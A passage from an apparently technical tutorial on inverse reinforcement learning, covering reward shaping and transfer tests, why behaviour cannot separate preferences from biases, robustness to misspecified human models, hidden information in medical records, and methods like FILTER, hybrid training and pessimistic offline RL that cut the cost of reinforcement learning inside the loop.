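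Their algorithm addresses the narrower problem of estimating how strongly an agent prefers one policy to another. They also point out that many imitation methods, such as matching feature averages, already plan for the worst-case reward, but only in the demonstrator's environment.

### Testing a recovered reward

On a test problem with a known reward, comparing the raw numbers would mark the shaped reward as wrong by 5 in two places. A fair comparison first removes the shaping by computing $Q$ and $V$ for each reward under the same reference policy, then replacing each reward with $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Shaping lowers $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ by the same $\Phi(s)$, so it cancels. Hao and colleagues use this normalisation, with the known average set to zero. With a reference policy that takes $a$ and $b$ equally often, the original and shaped rewards both become −0.5 for $a$, 0.5 for $b$ and 0 for leaving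 $x$ or $y$. If the scale has no meaning, one can also divide each reward by its overall size.

Agreement in this comparison holds only for the dynamics used in the calculation. In the rerouted task, the original reward still becomes −0.5 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$, but the shaped one becomes 2 and −2. Anyone who intends to use a reward elsewhere should therefore retrain on it under changed dynamics:

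1. Fit the reward in the original environment and freeze it.
2. Change where some actions lead, without changing what is good or bad.
3. Train a new policy from scratch on the frozen reward.
4. Score it under the true reward, next to a policy trained on the true reward and the old policy carried over unchanged.

Fu and colleagues tested a learned reward under changed dynamics by disabling two of a simulated ant's legs. Szot and colleagues retrained without changing the dynamics, which is an easier test for a reward that contains shaping to pass.

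In a simulator of sepsis treatment, Hao and colleagues compared two ways of using the same data to transfer a reward from one environment to another. One method estimates the reward in the first environment and then plans with it in the second, so any error in the estimate carries over into the new policy. The other solves both problems together, which cancels the leading part of that error. The experiment supported their analysis. Both methods rely on the same assumption about the known average reward, so neither protects against an error in that assumption.

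The change in step 2 has to break the cancellation that hides the shaping, as rerouting $a$ does. If the change only added a step with zero reward after $x$, the learner would still collect the 5 and then lose it, so the shaped reward would pass.

Step 4 requires the true reward, which is known only in test problems. In other cases, researchers can record the person in the changed environment and check whether the retrained policy predicts their choices. If the learner then trains on those recordings, the next test needs a different change to the environment.

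## When people do not act as the fitting method assumes

Nobody can observe a reward directly, so every fitting method infers it from behaviour, using a model of how a reward leads a person to act. Ng and Russell's inequalities assume that every action is optimal, maximum entropy fitting assumes a soft-optimal person, and Bayesian fitting usually assumes a Boltzmann-rational one. When the person departs from the model, the method can only adjust the reward, so it fits a reward that makes the departure look intended. The noise in the last two models can account for occasional mistakes, but a mistake that the person makes every time is interpreted as a preference.

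### A gym membership that goes unused

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0. Most fitting methods assume exponential discounting, where a reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, with weight $1/(1+kt)$, describes people better. With $k = 1$, a reward one step away counts for half as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away counts for a third as much.

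At the front desk, buying and then exercising is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, which beats going home. After the purchase, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, which is worse than going home. Skalse and Abate call a person naïve if they don't foresee this reversal, and so buy the membership and then go home. A sophisticated person foresees it and never buys the membership, while a resolute one sticks to the original plan and exercises. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

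Suppose a naïve person also chooses with some noise, following the Boltzmann formula with a rationality parameter of 1. They buy the membership 73% of the time, but then exercise only 27% of the time. A learner is given that going home is worth 0 and assumes exponential discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$. To explain the 27%, it assigns exercising, including its later benefits, a total value of −1, when the true value at that discount is $-16 + 0.9 \times 30 = 11$. Going home then looks like the best option after buying the membership, and it is worth 0, so the learner can explain the 73% only by giving the purchase itself a reward of +1. It infers that the person likes buying memberships and prefers going home to exercising, and further observations would only make it more confident.

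### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from irrationality

The obvious remedy is to infer the person's biases along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour doesn't contain enough information for this, even if the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every state. They call the link between reward and behaviour a planner, a function $p$ that takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy $\pi$. All of the person's skill and biases belong to the planner. The learner knows $\pi$ and looks for a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$. Their argument runs as follows:

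1. **Every reward fits.** For any reward, there is a planner that ignores it and returns $\pi$ regardless. The behaviour therefore rules out no reward at all.
2. **Guessing can be very costly.** Regret is the return that a policy loses compared with the best one. By a theorem of Everitt and colleagues, whatever policy the learner adopts, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible.
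3. **A preference for simplicity is the natural way out.** The learner could favour the pair with the shortest computer program, which is a formal version of Occam's razor.
4. **Some absurd pairs are nearly as short as possible.** Any pair that fits can be used to compute $\pi$, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. It takes very little extra code to turn that program into a planner that always returns $\pi$, paired with a reward of zero. It takes equally little to build a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, paired with a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward.
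5. **Reversing the signs also works.** If $(p, R)$ fits, so does $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ treats each reward as $p$ would treat its negative. The new pair is about as short as the old one.
6. **The pair that people would find reasonable is longer.** It has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a reasonable planner would have to reproduce that difference.

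If all six steps hold, a learner that prefers simplicity will choose an absurd pair. In the walker example, the fitted weights of −2.08 on length and −4.16 on mud, with a rationality parameter of 1, give the three routes probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Reversing all the signs, to weights of +2.08 and +4.16 and a rationality parameter of −1, gives the same probabilities. The reversed version describes a walker who loves mud and long walks but reliably chooses badly. Watching the walker cross other fields would not distinguish the two descriptions, because they predict the same choices there too.

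The sixth step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. It depends on how long the reasonable pair is compared with the shortest program for the behaviour, and human behaviour is itself very complicated. If the shortest program uses something like goals and limited planning, the reasonable pair could be the simplest of all, even though it contains more information than the behaviour. Similarly, the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe imply more than the events that actually happened, yet they may be the shortest description of those events.

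This objection doesn't affect the fourth and fifth steps. Even if the reasonable pair is the shortest, the absurd ones are only slightly longer, and a program that minimises is about as short as one that maximises. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help much, because a planner that always returns $\pi$ runs about as fast as $\pi$ itself. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex, which excludes the pairs described above but not a hybrid that ignores the reward in some states and pursues it greedily in others.

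### How far the replies go

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves propose adding normative assumptions about what counts as good or rational for the person, which observation cannot supply. Requiring the walker's rationality parameter to be positive is one such assumption, and it rules out the mud lover. People must share many of these assumptions, since they constantly judge each other's motives and mistakes and often agree. But in one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in another, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A learner built on one group's judgements may misread another group.

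Labelled cases are a second source of information, and they supply what behaviour alone lacks. If the learner knows the reward on some tasks, perhaps because an experimenter paid people to reach a stated goal, it can learn the planner there and use it elsewhere. This works only if people plan in the same way on the other tasks, and someone paid on the spot to exercise might show no sign of the reversal at the gym. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Shah and colleagues tried learning the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps in 2019 and found significant difficulties.

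One could also assume that everyone has the same biases and differs only in what they want. This rules out a planner that ignores the reward, because it would make everyone behave alike. But a shared planner that maximizes immediate reward still fits if each person's reward is 1 for the actions they habitually take. A shared planner that pursues the opposite of the reward also fits if each person's reward is reversed too. Assuming shared biases therefore helps only alongside another assumption about what people want.

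Looking inside the decision process can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a very strong poker hand and calls a bet against Bob, who is acting confidently. She may want the money and be judging her odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is better. She acts the same way in both cases but reasons differently. To use that difference, an observer needs to know which part of her reasoning represents the cards and which represents Bob, and this is itself hard to work out for a human brain.

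### Which modelling errors are harmless

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters which errors the inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2024) suppose that the learner assumes a model $f$ while the person really follows $g$. The learner observes the policy $g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward, and infers some reward $R_H$ for which $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$. The error is harmless if every such $R_H$ is equivalent to $R^*$. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

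| Model the learner assumes | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | The person follows any rule that gives every action some probability and makes the optimal actions the most likely | A wrong rationality parameter, and nothing else |
| Soft-optimal | A wrong entropy weight, and some others with no simple description | A wrong entropy weight, and nothing else |

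Any error outside these conditions can produce a reward that isn't equivalent to the true one. The optimal model leaves the ranking undetermined even when it is right, except in a task with one state and two actions. In the other two models, a wrong parameter still gives an equivalent reward, even if the parameter varies with the true reward, because it only rescales the result.

The Boltzmann model can tolerate people's mistakes even if the learner doesn't know how often they make them or which mistakes are more common, provided that the best action is always the most frequent one. The naïve gym-goer doesn't meet this condition, because at $\gamma = 0.9$ the best action after buying is to exercise, but they usually go home.

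A soft-optimal person can also violate the fitting method's assumptions. Suppose one gate leads straight to a reward of 1, and another leads to four paths, each with a reward of 0. With an entropy weight of 1, the choice among four paths is worth $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ to this person, who takes the second gate about 60% of the time, so a Boltzmann learner would wrongly infer that the second gate is better.

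For all three models, Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the learner's assumed discount factor or transition probabilities, however small, can change the optimal policies. They also measure the distance between the recovered reward and the true one, on a scale where 0 means that both rank policies the same way and 1 is the maximum. With either error, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible, and two rewards at that distance have almost nothing in common. The result for the discount factor requires only that actions sometimes affect what happens next.

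The cause is potential shaping, which cancels only at the discount factor the learner used to calculate it. In the earlier two-step task, action $a$ earns 0, $b$ earns 1, and neither leads to any later reward. A learner that assumes $\gamma = 0.91$ could infer a reward of 910 for $a$, followed by −1,000 for leaving the next state. These cancel at 0.91, so the inferred reward fits a person who prefers $b$. If the person's true discount factor is 0.90 and someone later plans with that value, $a$ appears worth $910 - 900 = 10$, so the new policy chooses it over $b$, which is worth 1.

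A learner is unlikely to propose a potential of 1,000 when the real difference in reward is 1. If it allowed potentials only up to 5, the same error in the discount factor could shift the comparison by at most 0.05, which could reverse a preference of 0.01 but not this one. The theorem describes the worst case over all rewards, so it doesn't imply that a typical fit is this inaccurate.

Small errors in the observed policy can also matter. Skalse and Abate prove that under any continuous model, including the Boltzmann and soft-optimal ones, opposite rewards can produce almost identical policies. If the Boltzmann person prefers one of two actions by 0.01, they choose it 50.25% of the time, compared with 49.75% if the preference is reversed. It would take about 40,000 observed choices for that gap to reach two standard errors. As Skalse and Abate acknowledge, their proof concerns people who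 are nearly indifferent to everything, so this result is less alarming in practice than the one about discount factors.

Experiments have found similar results. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues tested many models of human bias in 2021 and found that a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, while a more accurate model reduced them. Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that the learner's mistakes about which options the person had could sometimes be catastrophic.

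### When the discounting model is right

A learner can't identify the gym-goer's reward even if it knows exactly how they discount. Both rewards below fit a naïve person with $k = 1$ and a rationality parameter of 1.

| | True reward | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Probability of buying | 73% | 73% |
| Probability of exercising after buying | 27% | 27% |
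| Best plan at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

Skalse and Abate (2025) show that this is normally the case. They study tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps, and combine the Boltzmann formula with naïve, sophisticated and resolute planning. For naïve and sophisticated people, behaviour determines the reward up to a form of potential shaping adapted to their discounting.

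That adapted shaping preserves the person's behaviour but not the optimal policies under exponential discounting. For all three kinds of planner, and for any true reward, some other reward produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies at discount factor $\gamma$. This holds whenever some action affects which state comes next and $\gamma$ differs from the weight the person gives to the next step, which is 0.5 for the gym-goer. Setting $\gamma$ equal to that weight doesn't solve the problem in general, because in some environments the later weights still cause it.

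This matters most to someone who wants to help the gym-goer follow their more patient plans. A learner that only has to predict what the gym-goer will do in the same gym can use either reward.

If the learner already knows that buying has a reward of −1, only the true reward fits the person's choices. The person's inconsistency helps here. They weigh the effort of exercise against its benefits differently at the front desk and after buying, so the two choices together reveal the values of both the effort and the benefits. An exponential discounter's choices would reveal only the combined value.

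### Beliefs that look like preferences

Rawat and Rust describe inverse reinforcement learning and its economic counterpart as ways to infer preferences from people who maximise expected reward given their beliefs about the effects of their actions. The usual setting assumes that these beliefs are correct. Someone with mistaken beliefs plans with dynamics that differ from the real ones, and this is one of the errors to which none of the three standard models is robust.

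The driver chooses between a main road, with a return of −4, and a shortcut over a drawbridge, with a return of −2 if the bridge is down. The driver is soft-optimal and takes the shortcut 2% of the time, so the driver must estimate the shortcut's average return at about −8. That estimate depends on both how likely the driver thinks the bridge is to be up and how bad that would be, so a lower probability combined with a worse outcome can give the same behaviour.

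| Driver's belief that the bridge is up | Return from finding it up | Shortcut use after learning that the true figure is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −26 | 40% |
| 50% | −14 | 69% |
| 80% | −9.5 | 78% |

All three drivers behave identically until someone puts up a sign with the true probability. The city would want to know beforehand whether the sign will divert most of the traffic, but it can't tell from the recorded trips. A survey of what drivers believe would help. So would a trial of the sign with a few drivers, because once they know the probability, their response reveals the cost. The trial works only if drivers read the sign and believe it.

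### Information that the person had and the data lack

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider doctors who always give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, but the records omit blood pressure. Anyone fitting a reward to these records in the ordinary way would conclude that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time. Under a Boltzmann model with a rationality parameter of 1, B's advantage would be $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. A policy that maximises this reward gives everyone B, including the quarter who need A.

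Economic models like Rust's already allow for hidden information. But the standard version treats it as a fresh random draw at each decision, while a patient's low blood pressure, for example, may last through the whole treatment.

Benac and colleagues ask how much hidden information there would have to be for the doctors' decisions to look optimal. They give each patient record $n$ its own set of adjustments $z_n$ to a shared reward, and look for the smallest adjustments that explain the actions:

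$$\min_{z,\theta} \sum_n \|z_n\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{n,t}\big\|a_{nt} - \pi^*_{r_\theta}(z_n, x_{nt})\big\| \le \zeta.$$

Here $x_{nt}$ is the recorded state, $a_{nt}$ is the doctor's action, and $\zeta$ is the mismatch the analyst will accept. The size of $z_n$ would be uninformative if the reward could multiply it by an arbitrary number, since a tiny adjustment with a huge multiplier can have the same effect as a large adjustment with a small multiplier. The method therefore adds each adjustment directly to the reward, near chosen points in the space of recorded observations. It also counts an adjustment once per patient, however many decisions it explains.

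The method first fits an ordinary reward with every adjustment set to zero. It then freezes that reward and fits the adjustments, so that they account only for behavior that the recorded data could not explain. Benac and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, a cancer treatment simulator and intensive care records. They report that the adjustments were larger when more information was missing and that they separated cases according to the hidden factor.

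The method doesn't recover the missing blood pressure, and it can't distinguish a hidden reason from a mistake. It assumes that the doctors are close to optimal, so if some of them give A out of habit, it will count the habit as missing information. This normative assumption may be reasonable for specialists but not for overworked trainees. A large result is best treated as a sign that the records may be incomplete.

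If the aim is to imitate the doctors, a causal diagram of what influenced their decisions can show whether the missing information matters. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a complete graphical condition for when behavioural cloning can match an expert's performance.

### Demonstrators with a stated margin of error

The feasible-set approach of Kim and colleagues keeps every reward under which each demonstrator's shortfall stays within a stated limit, and needs no model of how people make mistakes. They require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all state–action pairs, because the limits mean little without a fixed scale. For example, a walker who always takes route A falls short of the best route by 2.08 under the maximum entropy weights, which breaks a limit of 0.5. Dividing the same weights by five reduces the shortfall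 to 0.42, which satisfies the limit.

For each demonstrator, the method computes how often they visit each state–action pair, with later visits discounted. Their normalised return is the sum, over all pairs, of each pair's frequency times its reward, so each limit becomes a set of linear conditions that standard software can handle.

A new demonstrator is informative if they go somewhere new and do reasonably well there. Suppose earlier demonstrators covered 50 state–action pairs, and a new one spends 20% of their discounted time outside them. Kim and colleagues prove that the set of rewards is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's limit is below $0.2/50 = 0.004$. This threshold is less strict than it looks, because the rewards sum to 1 and so are small numbers themselves.

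They also bound how badly an optimal demonstrator could score under any reward that remains. For any weighted mixture of the demonstrators, the optimal demonstrator's shortfall is at most the total difference between the mixture's visit frequencies and the optimal ones, plus the mixture's average limit. If a mixture of two specialists comes within 0.05 of the optimal frequencies and each specialist has a limit of 0.02, the shortfall is at most 0.07.

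Kim and colleagues compare their method with maximum entropy fitting that uses a separate rationality parameter for each demonstrator, and with methods that learn from a ranking of demonstrators. For each alternative, they construct data sets on which their own bound is arbitrarily small, but the optimal demonstrator still falls short of optimal by a fixed amount under the alternative's reward. One reason is that likelihood methods tend to give high rewards to actions that demonstrators take often, even if those actions aren't optimal. These data sets show that the alternatives can fail, but not how often they do. Kim and colleagues' method also did better in their experiments on grid worlds and on fine-tuning language models.

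The guarantees depend on the limits being accurate. A limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward, and one that is too loose excludes very little. Whoever sets the limit has to judge how far someone's behaviour falls short of what they want, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to make that judgement.

### Checks to run

Recordings made before the learner was introduced are the best data for these checks, because people may act differently when it is present.

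1. **Fit a simulated person who breaks the assumptions.** Choose a known reward, generate demonstrations from a naïve hyperbolic discounter or someone with wrong beliefs, and fit them with the intended method. Then train a policy and score it under the known reward. In the gym example at $\gamma = 0.9$, the trained policy earns −1 and the best one 8.9.
2. **Vary the discount factor and the dynamics.** Refit with several plausible values and compare the trained policies, not the reward numbers. If the policy changes between 0.90 and 0.95, the data don't support a confident choice.
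3. **Ask about the most common actions.** A Boltzmann fit needs the most frequent action in each state to be the best one. Show the person, or an independent expert, a sample of states and ask whether the usual action is what they would recommend. A habit that they regret is a reason to change the model.
4. **Look for patterns in the unexplained choices.** If doctors gave A at random 25% of the time, two successive decisions about a patient would both be A about 6% of the time. If a lasting hidden condition determines the treatment, the figure is 25%. Then compare doctors: if the choice of A follows the doctor and not the patient, habit is the likelier explanation.
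5. **Measure beliefs separately.** Ask people how likely they think the main outcomes are, and refit using their answers in place of the true probabilities. Where possible, tell some of them the true figures and see whether the fitted reward predicts how their behaviour changes.
6. **Include a few choices with known answers.** A price, a payment or an outcome that the person plainly wants to avoid can rule out a reversed reward, and may settle much more, as the price of the membership did.
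7. **Loosen the stated limits.** When using the feasible-set approach, double each demonstrator's limit and train again. If the policy changes, find out how the limits were chosen before relying on it.

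## The cost of reinforcement learning inside the loop

The loop that alternates between fitting a reward and training a policy uses the demonstrations only to fit the reward. During policy training, the learner searches by trial and error. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that this turns one imitation problem into a long series of reinforcement learning problems, even though having examples of good behaviour ought to make imitation easier than reinforcement learning.

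### A search among a million leaves

Reinforcement learning inside the loop can take a lot of computation. Suppose a task is a tree with 20 steps, each a choice between left and right, and every sequence of choices ends at a different leaf. The tree then has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, leaves. The demonstrator always goes left. Each candidate reward is 1 at a single leaf, which could be any of them, and 0 everywhere else.

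The learner can find out a leaf's reward only by visiting it. A leaf with no reward gives no information about where to look next, so the learner may have to try them all. For $|A|$ actions and $T$ steps, Swamy and colleagues prove that some tasks require on the order of $|A|^T$ interactions with the environment before the gap between the learner's return and the demonstrator's is at most half the best possible return. Training on the average of all past rewards, instead of the latest one, doesn't remove this requirement.

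The bound describes the worst case. A simulated robot that receives a small reward for every step forward can learn without visiting every state, because the rewards guide it along the way. Behavioural cloning would solve this particular tree from a single demonstration, which contains all 20 correct choices.

Much of the search is also unnecessary. A reward that scores the demonstrator above the current learner can still be high in places that neither has visited. Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a reward function with a second, spurious reward of 1 at a random leaf. A learner that has to find the optimal policy must search for such leaves in every round.

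Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it can skip the hunt. Write $J(\pi,f)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $f$, and $\pi_D$ for the demonstrator's policy. Suppose that over $N$ rounds the learner keeps up with the demonstrator on average:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[J(\pi_D,f_n)-J(\pi_n,f_n)\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

If the learner's policy in each round comes within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator under the reward player's current reward, its average shortfall under the true reward is at most $\varepsilon+\delta$. Here $\delta$ measures how much better the best fixed reward, chosen in hindsight, would have separated the learner from the demonstrator than the rewards the reward player chose. The true reward is one of the fixed candidates, so it can't separate them by more than the best candidate does. Ordinary gradient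 updates shrink $\delta$ towards zero over the rounds. The learner therefore never needs the optimal policy for a candidate reward. It only has to do as well as the demonstrator under that reward, which is much easier.

### Starting where the demonstrator has been

Demonstrations record where a good policy spends its time, so the learner can practise there. One of Swamy and colleagues' algorithms works backwards from the end of the task:

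1. Put the learner in a state that the demonstrator reached just before the last step, try the available actions, and learn the best one.
2. Keep that choice fixed. Start one step earlier, try each action, and let the choice already learned finish the episode.
3. Continue back to the first step.

In the tree, the learner tries two actions at each of 20 levels. That takes 40 trials and 420 moves, compared with up to a million trials of 20 moves each. The algorithm produces a separate policy for every step, which is awkward for long tasks. A second version trains one policy for all steps. It starts from a demonstrated state at a random time, takes a random action and then follows the current policy to the end.

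For either algorithm, the number of interactions needed in each round is at most of the order

$$\log\!\left(\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal F|}{\delta'}\right)\frac{T^3|A|^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal F|$ are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted training error and $\delta'$ is the permitted chance of failure. Going from 20 steps to 40 multiplies $T^3$ by eight, while the number of leaves grows from about a million to about a trillion. For short tasks, the guarantee is less impressive. With two actions, 20 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the fraction alone is 3.2 million, although the tree needs only 420 moves.

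When training starts from points throughout the task, the learner doesn't practise recovering from its own early mistakes. Its shortfall can therefore grow with the square of the horizon, up to $\varepsilon T^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is its average training error and $T$ is the number of steps. Suppose a 100-step task begins beside a cliff. The learner falls off at the first step 10% of the time, loses 1 at every step from then on, and makes no other mistakes. Averaged over 100 starting points, its error is only 0.001, so training looks almost perfect. But every real episode begins beside the cliff, so the average loss is $0.1\times100=10$. If training had always started there too, the measured error would have been 0.1, and the shortfall would grow only in proportion to the horizon.

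Behavioural cloning has the same quadratic worst case, but learning with resets (starting the learner in a chosen state) still has an advantage over it. Swamy and colleagues give an example with three parallel lanes, in which the demonstrator stays in the middle and only the bottom lane is bad. Suppose a fault makes the learner drift down one lane at the second step 10% of the time. A cloned policy keeps to the middle at the first step, as demonstrated, and sometimes ends up in the bottom lane permanently. A learner that sees how the rest of the episode goes will move to the top lane first, because a drift from there only takes it to the middle, and neither lane is bad.

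### FILTER

Swamy and colleagues' practical method, FILTER, resets the learner to a demonstrated state with a fixed probability and otherwise runs it from the usual start. A probability of 1 gives pure resets, and 0 gives the ordinary loop. The probability can instead be lowered during training, so that the learner finds a decent policy quickly and then corrects its early mistakes. The final shortfall is at most the smaller of the two methods' bounds, but nobody has proved how quickly mixed training reduces either kind of error.

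The experiments tested FILTER on five simulated tasks, with ten runs of each method. For three locomotion tasks, the learners had 25 demonstrations from a trained policy, and the simulator sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one. Without that noise, behavioural cloning already matches the demonstrator, so there would have been little to compare. The other two tasks put a simulated ant in large mazes, with an existing collection of demonstrations and no added noise. FILTER beat both cloning and a strengthened version of GAIL without resets in four of the five environments. Resetting half the time worked best for locomotion, and resetting every time worked best in the mazes.

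Ren and colleagues note that FILTER's strongest maze scores came from combining resets with training on the demonstrators' recorded actions. When they ran it with resets alone on a large ant maze, it scored zero. Resets shorten the search, but they may not be enough in a hard maze.

FILTER also needs a simulator that can start from any state. Many simulators allow this, but it is usually impossible with a physical robot. For example, Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can place a robot upside down in mid-air so that it can practise landing a backflip.

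### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

Many reinforcement learning algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer and repeatedly draw training batches from it. In *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, Wu and Choudhury (2024) fill half of each batch with demonstrated transitions, scored with the current reward. The learner then trains on high-reward states long before it can reach them, and it needs no resets.

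Their other change concerns the value of the next state $s'$ in each Q-function update, which the learner normally estimates from the action its own policy would take there. Early in training that action is often poor, so the estimate is too low. For a demonstrated transition, the learner also knows what the demonstrator did next. Wu and Choudhury combine the two actions, $a_D$ from the demonstrator and $a_\pi$ from the policy:

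$$V(s')=\sigma\log\!\left(e^{Q(s',a_D)/\sigma}+e^{Q(s',a_\pi)/\sigma}\right).$$

With $\sigma=1$ and Q-values of 5 for the demonstrator's action and 2 for the policy's, the estimate is 5.05, whereas using the policy's action alone would give 2. Including the policy's action helps to correct Q-values that are too high, because the policy tends to choose actions with such values.

The table gives the number of rounds needed to reach 70% of the demonstrator's return on four locomotion tasks, averaged over five runs. Each round includes 5,000 steps of policy training in the simulator.

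| Task | Maximum entropy loop | With demonstrations in the buffer | With both changes | Speed-up from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 | 18 times |
| Half-Cheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 | 2.13 times |
| Walker | 296 | 160 | 88 | 3.36 times |
| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 | 2.6 times |

The buffer alone made training only 1.05 to 1.9 times as fast, so most of the gain on Hopper and Half-Cheetah comes from the better value estimates. When Wu and Choudhury trained on demonstrations only, without the learner's own transitions, results got worse, probably because nothing in the data lowered the estimated value of states outside the demonstrations.

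Ren and colleagues use the same kind of mixed training in two algorithms. HyPE trains directly in the environment from its usual starting states. HyPER learns a model of the dynamics from both the learner's and the demonstrator's transitions, then resets the learner to demonstrated states inside that model, where resetting is always possible. On noisy locomotion tasks with 64 demonstrations, both needed fewer interactions than FILTER. In the large ant maze, HyPE alone did worse than cloning, and it overtook cloning only when the researchers added real resets. HyPER needed no real resets to outperform cloning, and it matched cloning's performance after about a tenth of the interactions that HyPE with resets needed.

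### Pessimism about untried actions

The learner can learn from the demonstrations in its buffer that going left in the tree is good, but not that going right is bad. Its Q-function may overrate paths it has never tried, and it will then waste time trying them. Wu and colleagues therefore train the policy with offline reinforcement learning. Many of these methods, which were designed for learning from a fixed data set, give low values to actions the data don't contain. For example, if no reward is below −1 and the discount is 0.9, an untried right turn can receive a value of −10, the lowest possible. The learner then goes left without checking the rest of the tree.

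A purely offline learner would get no data on the results of its own mistakes. Wu and colleagues avoid this by running the policy in every round and adding its trajectories to the data, so the learner can learn to recover from small errors.

They tested four offline algorithms on four locomotion tasks and counted the rounds until the policy held 90% of the demonstrator's return for five rounds in a row. The baseline was soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains a Q-function and a policy together, with the demonstrations already in its buffer. Pessimistic training with the offline algorithms needed fewer rounds than the baseline in 14 of the 16 combinations of algorithm and task. On Walker, it took between 6 and 107 rounds, compared with 597 for the baseline. Both exceptions were on Half-Cheetah, where two of the offline algorithms needed 150 and 180 rounds and the baseline needed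 92, so the choice of offline algorithm matters.

The difference was larger when exploration was hard. In a U-shaped ant maze, pessimistic training reached 97% of the demonstrator's performance, compared with 74% for cloning and 21% for soft actor-critic. On Half-Cheetah with a random action 1% of the time, soft actor-critic and pessimistic training both did about as well as the demonstrator. Pessimistic training therefore seems most worthwhile when exploration is hard, though all these tests were in simulation.

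### Learners that cannot follow the demonstrator

Resets and pessimism both keep the learner near the demonstrations, which is a poor strategy if the learner can't do what the demonstrator did. For example, a humanoid robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but unable to reach that point. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee success in this case with a number of interactions that grows only polynomially with the horizon. This follows from an earlier lower bound that holds even if the learner can query the demonstrator about any state.

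Their positive result depends on how much more the learner could improve its policy, at states the demonstrator visits, if it could choose any action, not only those its policy class allows. If this gap is small under every candidate reward, resets still work, and the gap adds an error that grows linearly with the horizon rather than quadratically.

The GUITAR method also adds starting states that a good policy within the learner's abilities would visit, taken for instance from the records of a mediocre robot with the same body. In one test, a barrier blocked the demonstrator's path through an ant maze, so the learner had to find another route. GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the maze. Its starting states came from the best policy available to the learner, which nobody would have in practice, so the test shows the benefit of good starting states but not how hard they are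 to find. When the learner's body had different proportions from the demonstrator's, it could not be reset to demonstrated states, but GUITAR still trained faster than the ordinary loop.

Pessimism can also keep a learner that trains inside a model of the dynamics from improving that model, because a policy that avoids everything the model predicts with uncertainty never collects the data needed to improve it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, therefore train a second policy just to gather data. This explorer looks for states where the predictions of several versions of the model differ, but only if the main policy could return from there to behaviour like the demonstrator's. The learner checks this by simulating the main policy for five steps and using the discriminator's scores for the last three. In a 500-step episode, the explorer controls 150 steps, in bursts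 of ten, and it is not used after training. Chen and colleagues report consistent gains in locomotion, navigation and manipulation tasks.

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove that with limited demonstrations, their algorithm needs the fewest environment interactions that any algorithm could guarantee, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee doesn't cover the computation between interactions.

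### Replacing the search with a planner

A learner that already knows where every action leads can calculate a good policy instead of searching for one. Route planning is the best-known case. A street grid of 20 by 20 blocks has about 138 billion shortest routes between opposite corners but only 441 intersections. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the best route, works outwards from one point and processes each intersection only once. This doesn't help in a tree, where paths never meet again after they split, so there are as many leaves as paths.

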